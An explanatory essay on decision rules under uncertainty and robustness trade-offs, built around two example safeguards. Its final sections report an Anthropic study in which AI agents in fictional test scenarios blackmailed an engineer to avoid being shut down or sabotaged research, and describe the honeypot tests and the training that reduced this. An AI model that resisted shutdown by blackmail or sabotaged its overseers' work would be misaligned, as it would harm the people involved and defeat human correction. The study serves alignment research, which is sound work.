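A designer can find the best design for a small ε, then a slightly larger one, and so on, and plot each design's nominal expected loss against its sensitivity. Gotoh and colleagues show that the resulting curve is close to the true frontier. They illustrate this with a shop that must order stock before it knows demand. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold units are worthless, and the shop loses 4 in goodwill for each customer it turns away. Demand is usually modest but occasionally very high.

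For the nominal distribution, the best order is 24 units, with an expected profit of 13.2 and a sensitivity of 211. With ε = 0.114, measured by a smooth divergence, the expected profit falls to 10.3 and the sensitivity to 190, so the shop gives up 22% of its expected profit to reduce its sensitivity by 10%. (Gotoh and colleagues put the reduction at 7.7%, which doesn't match their own figures.) With ε = 1.7, the order rises to 44 units, the expected profit falls to 3.3 and the sensitivity to 186. The first reduction costs about 0.14 in expected profit per point of sensitivity, and the second costs about 1.75.

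The uncertainty set determines whether the robust order is larger or smaller than the ordinary order of 24 units. Under the smooth divergence it is larger, because the worst losses come from running out of stock when demand is very high. Under the set that only caps how much more likely an outcome can become, it is smaller, at 18 units. This smaller order protects the shop if its best days become less likely, but it leaves the shop more exposed to high demand and is less robust than the ordinary order by the smooth measure. Under a Wasserstein set, every order within the range of past demand has the same sensitivity, so there is no reason to change the order unless ε is large.

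The shop can also shift the whole frontier in its favour instead of moving along it. Gotoh and colleagues consider a contract that lets the shop return unsold items to the supplier for 0.75 units of money each, in exchange for a fee paid in advance. The contract pays out when sales are poor, so it offsets some of the largest losses. With an order of 44 items and a fee equal to the average payout, expected profit stays at 3.3 while the sensitivity falls from 186 to 178. A real supplier would probably charge more than the average payout, which would reduce this gain.

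### The running example on a frontier

The introduction to safeguards S and R took zero as the nominal share of unanticipated failures. Designers who know that their list is incomplete might instead set the nominal q at 5%. Let the loss be the share of failures that get past the safeguard. S lets through 2% of anticipated failures and 80% of unanticipated ones, so its expected loss is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.059.

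Its sensitivity, measured by the standard deviation of the loss between the two types of failure, is

(0.80 − 0.02) × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.170.

R lets through 15% of each type, so its expected loss is 0.15 and its sensitivity is zero. At this nominal q, choosing R results in 91 extra failures per 1,000.

A designer could also send a random share w of cases to R and the rest to S. The expected loss would be 0.059 + 0.091w, and the sensitivity would be 0.170(1 − w). As w goes from 0 to 1, these points form a straight line from S to R. At every point on the line, reducing sensitivity by 0.01 raises the expected loss by about 0.005.

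A better intermediate design, such as a hypothetical safeguard that stops 95% of anticipated failures and 60% of unanticipated ones, would bend the line outward.

| Design | Expected loss at q = 5% | Worst-case sensitivity | Loss at q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.254 |
| Half the cases to S, half to R | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.202 |
| Compromise safeguard | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.155 |
| R | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |

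The compromise safeguard beats the half-and-half mixture in every column. But a safeguard that stopped 92% of anticipated failures and 50% of unanticipated ones would be no improvement on mixing, because a designer could get the same result by sending six cases in 13 to R and the rest to S. Compared with S, a new design improves on mixing only if it gains more than five points against unanticipated failures for each point it loses against anticipated ones, and the compromise safeguard gains 40 points while losing three.

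By the total-variation formula, the worst expected loss under S is 0.059 + 0.39ε, since its largest and smallest losses differ by 0.78. This reaches R's 0.15 at ε = 0.233. At that point, the worst change raises q, the share of unanticipated failures, by half of ε, from 5% to the break-even share of one in six. With only S and R available, a designer who minimises worst expected loss therefore chooses S for any smaller ε and R for any larger one. No mixture of the two does better than the better one alone. Adding the compromise safeguard creates a middle range, in which it is the best choice if the highest value q could reach is between 7% and 29%.

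This result depends on only q changing. If the designer also doubts the success rates, the uncertainty set should include cases where more of the individual failures get through. Each failure then counts as a loss of 0 or 1, and the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected loss. This gives a sensitivity of 0.236 for S and 0.357 for R, so R now looks more fragile than S.

### When is the price small?

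A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point. If a designer moves a small distance d from the design with the lowest nominal loss, that loss rises roughly in proportion to d², while the sensitivity may fall in proportion to d. If the two changes are equal at d = 1, then at d = 0.1 the fall in sensitivity is ten times the rise in nominal loss. The first improvement in robustness can therefore add very little nominal loss, much as the risk-averse forester gave up little yield to avoid the largest fires. This argument doesn't show how far the curve stays nearly flat, and it doesn't apply to a choice between two fixed safeguards such as S and R.

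In automatic control, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) studied a controller that keeps a system near a target using noisy measurements (*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*). The cost depends on the square of each error and each correction. An imaginary adversary can choose any noise distribution within a set distance of the nominal one. They report that the robust controller significantly lowered the worst-case cost, with "virtually no performance loss" if the nominal distribution was right.

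The robust controller is also simple. The adversary does best by making the noise more variable, because the controller can estimate and subtract a constant bias. Engineers can therefore protect the system by assuming more variable noise in their model and designing the controller in the usual way.

If the controller can observe the system perfectly and the noise averages zero, robustness causes no loss of performance, because the same controller is best for every such distribution of noise. These results assume that the engineers know how the system responds to each correction. The adversary can change the noise, but it can't make the brakes stick or reverse the steering, so the small loss of performance applies to only some of what could go wrong.

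### Why the smallest decline can be misleading

Many robustness tests measure the percentage drop in a system's performance after a shift. A bad system can score well on these tests because its performance was already low.

In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this in AI models that forecast where road users will move. They took about 45,000 driving scenarios from a public Waymo data set and withheld certain kinds for testing, such as crowded scenes, dangerous situations and unusual road layouts. They compared four well-known models with a naive one that received a vehicle's past movements but not the map or other traffic. Each model made six predictions per vehicle, and the error was the distance between the vehicle's final position and the closest prediction.

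On the crowded scenes, the naive model's error rose by only 12%, the smallest percentage of the five models, compared with 21% for Wayformer and 27% for AutoBot. But its rise was the largest in metres, from 11.4 to 12.8, while Wayformer's error rose from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. On the unusual road layouts, the naive model's error fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.7 metres. The withheld layouts were mostly long, straight roads, which may have been easier for a model that couldn't see the map. Wayformer's error on them was still only 2.9 metres.

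Predicted collisions show the same problem. In the dangerous situations, the share of AutoBot's forecasts that came too close to another road user rose by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%. The naive model's share rose by only 8%, from 4.9% to 5.3%. AutoBot had the largest percentage rise of the five models but still the lowest rate. The other three models did worse than the naive one on this measure, even though they forecast positions more accurately.

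Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. The quality score compares the model's errors with those of the naive model, and the stability score compares them with the errors the same model makes when the training and test scenarios are a random mixture. The models' rankings on the two scores were nearly opposite. But they trained each model only once per test, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

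Worst-case sensitivity has the same weakness if people read it without the expected loss. Suppose engineers improve S so that it stops 99.5% of anticipated failures instead of 98%, and still stops 20% of unanticipated ones. The new version is better at any q below 100%. Yet its sensitivity rises from 0.170 to 0.173, because the gap between its success rates on the two types of failure has widened. Its loss also grows 5.4-fold when q goes from 5% to 30%, compared with 4.3-fold for the old version. A designer who looked only at stability would therefore reject the better version. Comparing the expected losses at each q avoids this mistake.

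### Who decides what counts as safety?

So far, one designer has chosen both axes. In practice, the people who want more safety are often not the people who must give something up for it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines this problem for AI companies. In its basic model, a company will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. Someone who wants more safety can invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the company to accept a larger loss. Inventing better techniques moves the frontier, as the return contract did for the shop, while persuasion moves the company along it.

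The model works well if the company shares that person's beliefs about the risks but is short of time, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. It also works if safety-minded employees can negotiate with the company and choose which measures it spends its safety budget on. In either case, whoever picks the measures is trying to get the most safety per unit of cost, under the same definition of safety.

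Redwood Research argues that the model no longer applies if the company is responding to people with different beliefs. If it wants to satisfy worried staff, it will choose the measures that reassure them at the lowest cost. If outside assessors have to defend their judgements to the public, the company will concentrate on risks the assessors can explain. A law may require measures that inspectors can easily check, even if better ones exist. In such cases, political feasibility may matter more than how much safety a measure provides for its cost.

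The two sides may also disagree about which failures to include. One definition that Redwood Research has used measures safety assuming that an AI model is scheming (secretly working against its developers) and usefulness assuming that it is not. A company that considers scheming impossible would see no benefit in an intervention that scored well on this definition of safety. Measuring more accurately how much the intervention reduces usefulness would not settle the argument, because the two sides would still disagree about whether the failures it prevents belong in the uncertainty set.

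## Which decision rule should choose between them?

Suppose the designers of S and R have settled which failures to count and agree that q, the share of unanticipated failures, is between 0 and 20%, but have no idea where in that range. S stops between 82.4% and 98% of all failures, depending on q, and R stops 85% whatever q is.

A choice between two options needs no special rule when one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well in every case and better in some. For example, the improved version of S that stops 99.5% of anticipated failures dominates the original. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among decision theorists that decisions should respect dominance. But neither S nor R dominates the other, because S is better when q is below one in six and R is better when it is above. Decision theorists have proposed several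 rules for such cases, and these rules lead to different choices.

| Rule | What the designer compares | S | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, every q equally likely | Average share stopped | 0.902 | 0.850 | S |
| Maximin | Lowest share stopped | 0.824 | 0.850 | R |
| Minimax regret | Largest shortfall from the better option | 0.026 | 0.130 | S |
| Info-gap, if 90% is good enough | Highest q at which the option is good enough | 10.3% | None | S |
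| Info-gap, if 85% is good enough | Highest q at which the option is good enough | 16.7% | Any | R |

### Can anyone give probabilities for the unforeseen?

A designer who maximises expected utility starts with a prior, which gives each possible value of q a probability, and chooses the option with the best average result. The share of failures stopped changes linearly with q, so only the average q matters. If every value from 0 to 20% is equally likely, the average is 10%, and S stops 90.2% of failures on average.

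The main argument for this rule is consistency. *Maximin Safety* (2015) mentions two principles that the rule satisfies. Under the independence of irrelevant alternatives, adding a third option that the designer wouldn't choose doesn't change the choice between the first two. Under the sure-thing principle, a designer who would choose S after learning that a new law will pass, and also after learning that it won't, should choose S before finding out.

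Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, adds that careful study of how to avoid dominated choices leads almost inevitably to personal probabilities. In the running example, anyone who chooses S to stop as many failures as possible acts as if the average q were below one in six, so they may as well ask whether they believe that.

These probabilities, however, may have no basis. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, describes a solution that goes back to Laplace, which is to treat all states as equally likely if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. But a designer can do this in more than one way. Suppose q could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%. One designer treats every value as equally likely, which gives an average of about 25%, and chooses R. Another doesn't know even the order of magnitude and spreads the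 probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that 0.5–5% is as likely as 5–50%. This gives an average of about 11%, and the designer chooses S. The engineer Ben-Haim (2010) calls it a common error to think that a uniform distribution expresses complete ignorance, because anyone who uses one is making a definite claim about what is likely.

An arbitrary prior does less harm if the decision doesn't depend on its details. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003) recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. With q between 0 and 20%, its average would have to rise from 10% to more than 16.7% for R to be the better choice. The designers can discuss whether that is plausible without agreeing on a whole distribution.

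### How much should the worst case count?

Maximin requires no probabilities. The designer finds each option's worst result and chooses the option whose worst result is best. The rule comes from Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), and its appeal is that it guarantees a minimum result. Under maximin, the designer would choose R, because it stops at least 85% of failures for any q in the set, while S could stop as few as 82.4%.

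Guaranteeing the best worst case can mean giving up very large possible gains. In an example from Sniedovich, a stranger leaves some envelopes on a doorstep and lets the householder open only one. One envelope contains either 201 or 202 dollars. Another contains 2 dollars or one of five larger amounts, from about 100,000 to 500 million. Under maximin, the householder takes the first envelope, because 201 is more than 2.

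The maximin choice also depends heavily on the highest value of q in the set. It is S if q can be at most 16%, but R if q can reach 17%. Few designers could say which limit is right, and R is 13 points worse than S if there are no unanticipated failures.

The choice between S and R may hardly matter in the worst case. Suppose that in a war S would stop 3% of failures and R 4%. Under a worst-case rule, a designer who includes the war must choose R for that one percentage point, however the two compare in peacetime. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which deals with infrastructure investment, gives this as a weakness of judging plans by their highest possible cost.

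Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules through axioms, conditions that a reasonable choice should meet. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that Milnor's axioms for maximin still lead to maximin if the possible results in different states overlap. If the results in some states are always worse than in all the others, as in the war, a designer can ignore those states and still satisfy the axioms.

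A defender of maximin can reply that the set should include only cases worth preparing for. Sniedovich quotes similar advice from the literature on worst-case planning, which is to choose scenarios "among genuinely likely values". But following this advice requires judgements of probability, which maximin was supposed to avoid.

### Using several priors

In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a decision rule that falls between expected utility and maximin. It fits a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg made famous. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on the first urn than the second. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because people who thought red had less than an even chance there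 should be happy to bet on black.

Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the decision maker has a set C of priors and judges each option by its lowest expected utility. Option f is at least as good as option g if

min E_P[u(f)] ≥ min E_P[u(g)], each taken over every prior P in C.

If the chance of drawing red from the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour has at worst a 30% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the first urn.

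Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from axioms. One of these, uncertainty aversion, says that someone who is indifferent between two options should find a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, a person who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has an even chance of winning, whatever is in the second urn.

The choice between S and R depends only on the highest average q among the priors. If the averages range from 5% to 15%, S is expected to stop at least 86.3% and is the better choice. If any prior has an average above one in six, the designer chooses R. The rule gives the same answer as maximin if the set includes a prior that gives probability 1 to q being 20%.

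*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected utility across the priors is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. If some priors favour S and others favour R, neither choice is objectively rational. A designer who then picks R out of caution is expressing an attitude to uncertainty that someone with the same evidence could reasonably not share.

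### Minimising regret

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Savage's minimax regret rule, usually traced to *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. It favours S, whose maximum regret is 0.026 (when q is 20%), over R, whose maximum regret is 0.13 (when q is zero).

It also gives a more sensible answer for the two envelopes. Taking the one with 2 dollars or a fortune risks a regret of at most 200 dollars, while taking the other risks nearly 500 million. In the war, too, S falls short of R by only one point, so the war has little effect on the decision. Infrastructure planners call the rule Least Worst Regret and, according to *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, like it because it is cautious and needs no probabilities.

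But a designer who avoids probabilities by using minimax regret makes the same choice as one with a uniform prior whenever the difference between two options is linear in q. Let D(q) = 0.78q − 0.13 be R's advantage over S. The largest regret from choosing S is D(0.2), and the largest regret from choosing R is −D(0). The first is larger exactly when D(0) + D(0.2) is positive, which means that R is better at the midpoint of the range. Because D is linear, its value at the midpoint is also R's average advantage under a uniform prior.

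By the same calculation, if the range of q starts at zero, the maximin choice changes from S to R when the upper limit passes one in six (about 17%). The choice under the other two rules changes when the upper limit passes one in three (about 33%), where the midpoint of the range is one in six. With an upper limit of 20%, the choice is therefore R under maximin and S under the other two rules.

Minimax regret can also favour a mixture. If the designer sends one case in six to R and the rest to S, the largest regret falls from 0.026 to 0.022, and the regret is equal at both ends of the range.

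The rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose that q could be as high as 30%. The largest regret is then 0.104 for S and 0.13 for R, so the designer chooses S. Now suppose a supplier offers a third safeguard, T, which stops 83% of anticipated failures and every unanticipated one. At q = 30%, T would stop 88.1% of failures, which raises the largest regret for S to 0.135. The largest regret for R remains 0.13, and for T it is 0.15. Adding T therefore makes the designer switch from S to R, even though they don't choose T.

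A possible reply is that T shows how much better the designer could have done at q = 30%. This matters to someone who may later face an inquiry into the alternatives, and RAND gives not wanting to look foolish in retrospect as one reason to use regret. The reply is weaker if people can add options just to change the result, so the designers should agree on the options before they calculate anything.

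Savage also saw problems with using the rule in groups. As RAND reports, a view counts the same however many people hold it, and members can change the outcome by lying about the weights they give to different futures. He recommended the rule only as a practical guide for people who are vague about the probabilities and would find even the largest loss acceptably small. By 1972, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statistics.

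Labarre, Loustau and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the rule to forest planning in *Integrating Wildfire Risk into Robust Forest Management Optimization*. They studied the Landes de Gascogne in France, where wildfires burned more than 60,000 hectares in 2022, and simulated five ways of managing pine and seven of managing oak, with and without a fire. In each scenario, they scored the worst method 0% and the best 100%. They then looked for the mixture of methods with the highest minimum score, which is the same as minimising the largest relative regret.

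For timber, Labarre and colleagues found a mixture that scored at least 60% in every scenario. It combined productive pine with oak that yielded little timber but suffered no fire damage. For carbon storage, the best mixture guaranteed only 20%. Both guarantees cover a fairly narrow set of scenarios, because the worst result they allowed for each method was one standard deviation worse than expected. If results follow a bell curve, about one in six is worse than that.

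### When is a safeguard good enough?

A designer with a target to meet can use info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed for cases in which nobody knows how large the errors in the estimates could be. The designer works out how wrong the estimates can be before each safeguard misses the target, starting with a best estimate of q and a minimum acceptable result, r. An option's robustness is the largest α for which the result is at least r whenever q lies within α of the estimate. The designer chooses the option with the greatest robustness.

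The choice between S and R depends on the target. Suppose the estimate of q is 5% and a regulator requires the safeguard to stop 90% of failures. S meets this target until q reaches 10.3%, so its robustness is 5.3 percentage points, while R never meets it. If the target is 85%, R always meets it, while S does so only until q reaches 16.7%.

Ben-Haim uses such reversals to argue that info-gap differs from maximin. If the designers know that q could reach 20%, neither safeguard can guarantee the 90% target. A designer who uses maximin chooses R, which is certain to miss the target. One who uses info-gap chooses S, which meets the target over part of the range. Ben-Haim adds that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is also the most likely to succeed, even though nobody has calculated the probability.

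The theory also has a measure of opportunity, which is how wrong the estimate must be for a much better result than expected to become possible. S could stop 97% of failures if q were 1.3% or less, but R could not at any value of q. An entrepreneur may care more about opportunity than robustness, but opportunity is seldom the main concern in safety.

Sniedovich objects that info-gap is maximin in another form. In the equivalent maximin game, the designer chooses a safeguard and a value of α, and nature then chooses the worst case within α of the estimate. The designer scores α if the safeguard still meets the target and nothing if it doesn't. The maximin solution is the info-gap choice. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* identifies info-gap's measure of robustness with an older one called the radius of stability. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice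 as maximin by assuming a suitable belief about the size of the errors, but he replies that real decision makers can't adjust their beliefs to get the result they need.

Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the method searches outwards from an estimate that may be badly wrong. The calculation stops at the first α where the safeguard misses its target, so nothing further away affects the result. With a target of 90%, S has the same robustness whether q could reach 20% or 100%.

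The estimate can also determine the decision. In one of Sniedovich's examples, an investor divides money between two securities and needs an average value of at least 10 per unit. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust plan puts 60% in the first security. As the estimates change gradually from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, that share rises from 0% to 100%.

Ben-Haim denies that the analysis is local, because α has no upper limit and the method never assumes that the estimate is right. Both points are true, but they don't answer the objection that results beyond the first failure have no influence on the choice. This does little harm for S and R, because the share stopped by S falls steadily as q rises, and with a target of 90% the designer chooses S for any estimate up to 10.3%. Where several quantities are uncertain, as in the investment example, a designer can repeat the calculation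 from very different estimates and check whether the choice changes. *Review 2-2022* (2022) continued the dispute by criticising a more recent chapter by Ben-Haim under the label "voodoo decision making".

In robust decision making, a method from RAND, analysts use a computer to generate a large and varied set of futures instead of relying on one estimate. They calculate each strategy's regret in every future, according to several views of what matters. They then look for a strategy with small regret across a wide range of futures, search for futures in which it fails, and try to improve it. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes this as stress-testing strategies to reach better decisions without needing better predictions.

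When comparing S and R, the analysts might consider both the view that all failures do equal harm and the view that an unanticipated failure does ten times as much harm as an anticipated one. On the first view, the regret for S is at most 26 per 1,000 failures. On the second, it can be as high as 1,196, measured in anticipated failures. The regret for R is at most 130 on either view. The analysts could then tell the designers that R is a reasonable choice if they can accept a regret of 130, and that S does badly if unanticipated failures are very harmful and q is much above 2%.

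This doesn't settle how small the regret must be, or in how many futures it must be that small. RAND accepts that the final choice rests on moral and political judgements. In its view, the benefit is that people know which futures and values they have treated as unimportant.

### What if the set leaves out the failure that occurs?

If q is 50%, S stops only 59% of failures. A designer who considered only values up to 20% would have calculated a worst case of 82.4% and a largest regret of 0.026, and could not have foreseen this from either figure. The info-gap method sets no limit on the error, but even it varies only the quantities in the model. If R depends on trained staff and a strike keeps them at home, R may stop fewer than 85% of failures, and no value of q represents that.

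RAND advises analysts to include doubtful futures, because leaving out an important one does more harm than including an impossible one. If a doubtful future affects the decision, they can examine it more closely and remove it if it proves implausible. But they can't include every imaginable future, since the full set would support no conclusion about what to do. RAND also cites research showing that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event to stories about gradual change. A group that writes its own scenarios may therefore overlook problems that build up slowly.

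Preparing the set carefully can help. RAND cites Shell, which responded more nimbly to the collapse of oil prices in the early 1980s because its managers had already thought through a scenario that included one. But one success doesn't show how often such exercises include the future that actually occurs. A designer who thinks the set is too small can assume a higher q or more harmful surprises, but has to make that judgement before applying any of the rules.

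### How do severity and cost change the break-even share?

So far, the comparison of S and R has mostly treated all failures as equally harmful and both safeguards as equally expensive. Let an anticipated failure do one unit of harm and an unanticipated failure do k units. Let R cost c more than S for each failure that occurs, measured in the same units. The average harm per failure under S is

0.02(1 − q) + 0.80qk,

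and under R, with the extra cost included, it is

0.15(1 − q) + 0.15qk + c.

R is the better choice when its total is smaller, which means that

0.65qk > 0.13(1 − q) + c.

The left side is the harm that R prevents by stopping more unanticipated failures. The right side is the harm that R allows by stopping fewer anticipated ones, plus its extra cost. Solving for q gives the break-even share,

q* = (0.13 + c) / (0.13 + 0.65k).

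| Harm of an unanticipated failure, k | Extra cost of R per failure, c | Break-even share q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.065 | 2.9% |

For any two safeguards, let a be the specialised one's advantage against anticipated failures and b the robust one's advantage against unanticipated ones. The robust safeguard is better when

bqk > a(1 − q) + c, or q > (a + c) / (a + bk).

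If c is at least as large as bk, the robust safeguard isn't worth its cost even if every failure is unanticipated.

The severity of unanticipated failures can matter more than the choice of rule. Let k be the harm from an unanticipated failure divided by the harm from an anticipated one. With q between 0 and 20% and no extra cost, a uniform prior and minimax regret both favour R over S once k exceeds 1.8, while maximin favours R once k exceeds 0.84. The three rules therefore disagree only when k is between 0.84 and 1.8.

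The cost per failure also depends on how often failures occur. Suppose R costs an extra 650 units a year and k = 10. With 10,000 failures a year, c is 0.065 and the break-even share is 2.9%. With only 1,000, c is 0.65 and the break-even share is 11.8%. A robust safeguard with high fixed costs is therefore harder to justify where failures are rare, unless k is very large.

When k is uncertain, a designer who minimises expected harm should use its average value, which may differ greatly from its typical value. Suppose 99% of unanticipated failures do no more harm than an anticipated one, but 1% do 1,000 times as much. The average k is then about 11 and the break-even share about 1.8%, although a typical k is at most 1.

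### Harm that nobody can undo

A designer who chooses S can often limit the damage from a wrong choice by switching to R after a few bad surprises, but not if the first surprise is irreversible. An estimate of the harm from an irreversible surprise must also include everything people lose afterwards. After a fire in an ordinary office, the owner pays for repairs, but a fire in an archive with the only copies of its documents also deprives later readers of everything they would have learned from them.

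Small annual risks of such harm add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an unanticipated failure that would be irreversible if it got past the safeguard. S lets through 80% of unanticipated failures and R 15%, so the annual chance of disaster is 0.8% with S and 0.15% with R, a difference of only 0.65 percentage points. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 33% with S and 7% with R.

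Treating irreversible harm as infinitely bad makes the comparison impossible, because R also lets through some unanticipated failures, so both safeguards would have infinite expected harm. If the designer compared only the chance of disaster, they would have to choose the safeguard with the lower chance, however small the difference, however much more it cost and however much ordinary harm it allowed. If k is very large but finite, people can at least debate how large it should be.

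### Can past surprises provide estimates of q and k?

An old list of anticipated failures can be better evidence about q than the current one, because it was written before later failures happened. The designers can count how many failures from the past ten years were missing from the list they used ten years ago. They need the written list, because people tend to remember having expected what later happened. They also need to be strict about vague entries. If the list includes "human error", almost any failure could count as anticipated, even if nobody tuned the safeguard to it.

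Suppose six of the 200 failures since then were missing from the old list, which suggests a q of about 3%. If k is 1, S is clearly better. If k is 10, R is better on this estimate when c is 0, but the two are almost equal when c is 0.065. With only six missing failures, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true q could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

Even if the record contains no surprises, q could still be above the break-even share. The chance of seeing none in n independent failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that q is below 2%, the designers need a record of about 150 failures without a surprise. For 0.2%, the break-even share when k is 100, they need about 1,500. So designers need a longer record to justify S when surprises are more harmful.

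Another way to estimate q, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, uses the kinds of failure that have occurred exactly once. If 12 of 200 recorded failures were each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is roughly 12/200, or 6%. This may overestimate q, because designers can anticipate some kinds of failure before they occur. It may also underestimate q, because it assumes the causes of failure stay the same. Comparison with an old list has the same weakness, since a decade of stable conditions provides little evidence about what will happen after a distribution shift.

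Estimating k is harder still. Designers can divide the average harm of past surprises by the average harm of anticipated failures, but their records may not include the rare, severe surprises. If one surprise in 100 is 1,000 times as harmful as the rest, a record of 20 surprises has an 82% chance of containing none of the severe ones. In that case, the designers would estimate k at 1 instead of 11 and put the break-even share at 16.7% instead of 1.8%. Near misses can help because they show how much harm a surprise might have done if luck had not limited it. They are especially important for irreversible failures, since an organisation that has suffered one may no longer exist to record it.

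## Does safety training aimed at known failures carry over to new ones?

In safety training, developers show an AI model examples of good behaviour or reward it for behaving well. They can't test this training on failures nobody has thought of, but they can leave some known failures out of it and then test the model on those. If training against one kind of misconduct also reduces the kinds they left out, it may help against kinds nobody has thought of.

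*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025, Anthropic had reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues wanted training that would stop this and also improve behaviour in situations they hadn't tested.

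### The blackmail test

In the test, the model works as an agent, meaning it can read emails and use other tools without a person approving each step. Its instructions give it a strong goal, and it then finds an unethical way to pursue that goal. For example, an AI whose goal is to serve American interests reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave while they are watching. The misconduct rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

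Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour to earlier safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chatting. They suggest that in an unfamiliar agent task, a model falls back on the text it learned from before safety training, including science fiction about hostile AIs, and continues the scenario like a dramatic story. In one of the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. But it still misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

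### Training near the test and far from it

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model declined the unethical act, totalling 30 million tokens (word fragments). Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

The team then improved the responses by generating them with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to follow established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to give ethical reasons instead of ignoring the temptation. In one response, an AI that could have altered performance data noted that this would falsify records, and planned to object through proper channels. Training on the best set of responses cut misconduct to about 3%, and expanding that set to 85 million tokens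 cut it to about 1%.

The broader training data consisted of chats in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, and it contained no honeypots. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks how much automated defences should be allowed to disrupt the network without human approval. The model discusses ways to respond faster but declines to recommend a figure, because the people responsible for the grid should decide. Three million tokens of these chats reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of honeypots.

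| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Honeypots, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, model declines and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on advice also had the best overall misconduct score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behaviour.

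This result depended on more than the choice of a distant subject. As the last step in preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out principles for its models. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, higher than the 15% from the plainest honeypot data. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting of the honeypot responses, so better responses may explain some of the advice data's advantage.

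### Why was there no trade-off?

The robust safeguard R stops 13 percentage points fewer of the anticipated failures than the specialised safeguard S. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, the broad data matched the narrow data on the narrow data's own target, used far fewer tokens and did better on the wider assessment. Robustness therefore brought almost no loss on that target, and a developer choosing between these two datasets would not need a decision rule.

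One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier safety training left a lot of room for improvement, since it had included hardly any agent tasks. This fits Kitano's suggestion that trade-offs may hold only in well-optimised systems. Another possible reason is that training examples can affect behaviour in situations unlike the ones they describe. An example about a copyright dispute can change how a model behaves in a blackmail scenario if the same habits of reasoning affect both.

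A trade-off could still appear once developers have made the easy improvements. Both misconduct rates are about 1%, so the test can't detect a small difference between the two kinds of training. The token count also leaves out the computing needed to rewrite each response, and it doesn't measure whether the trained model is too cautious. Anthropic designed the training, the honeypots and the wider assessment, and ran most of the experiments on its own small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results.

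### Documents about principles

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training that contained almost no demonstrations of what to do. They generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well, and trained a model on them before its ordinary chat training. With a large and carefully prepared set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail and many described only difficult conversations with users. This result isn't directly comparable with the 1% in the table, because the starting rates and the later training were different.

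The benefit also survived further training. When the team rewarded several versions of a small model for harmless behaviour, the versions that had learned from the documents kept their advantage. This matters because developers usually add such material early, and it would be of little use if later training erased its effect.

Training a model on documents about how it should behave may work by changing what the model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents of this kind, then gave both the same safety training. The models adopted different values. An example of good conduct can be explained by many different reasons, and the documents seem to influence which reason the model carries over to new situations.

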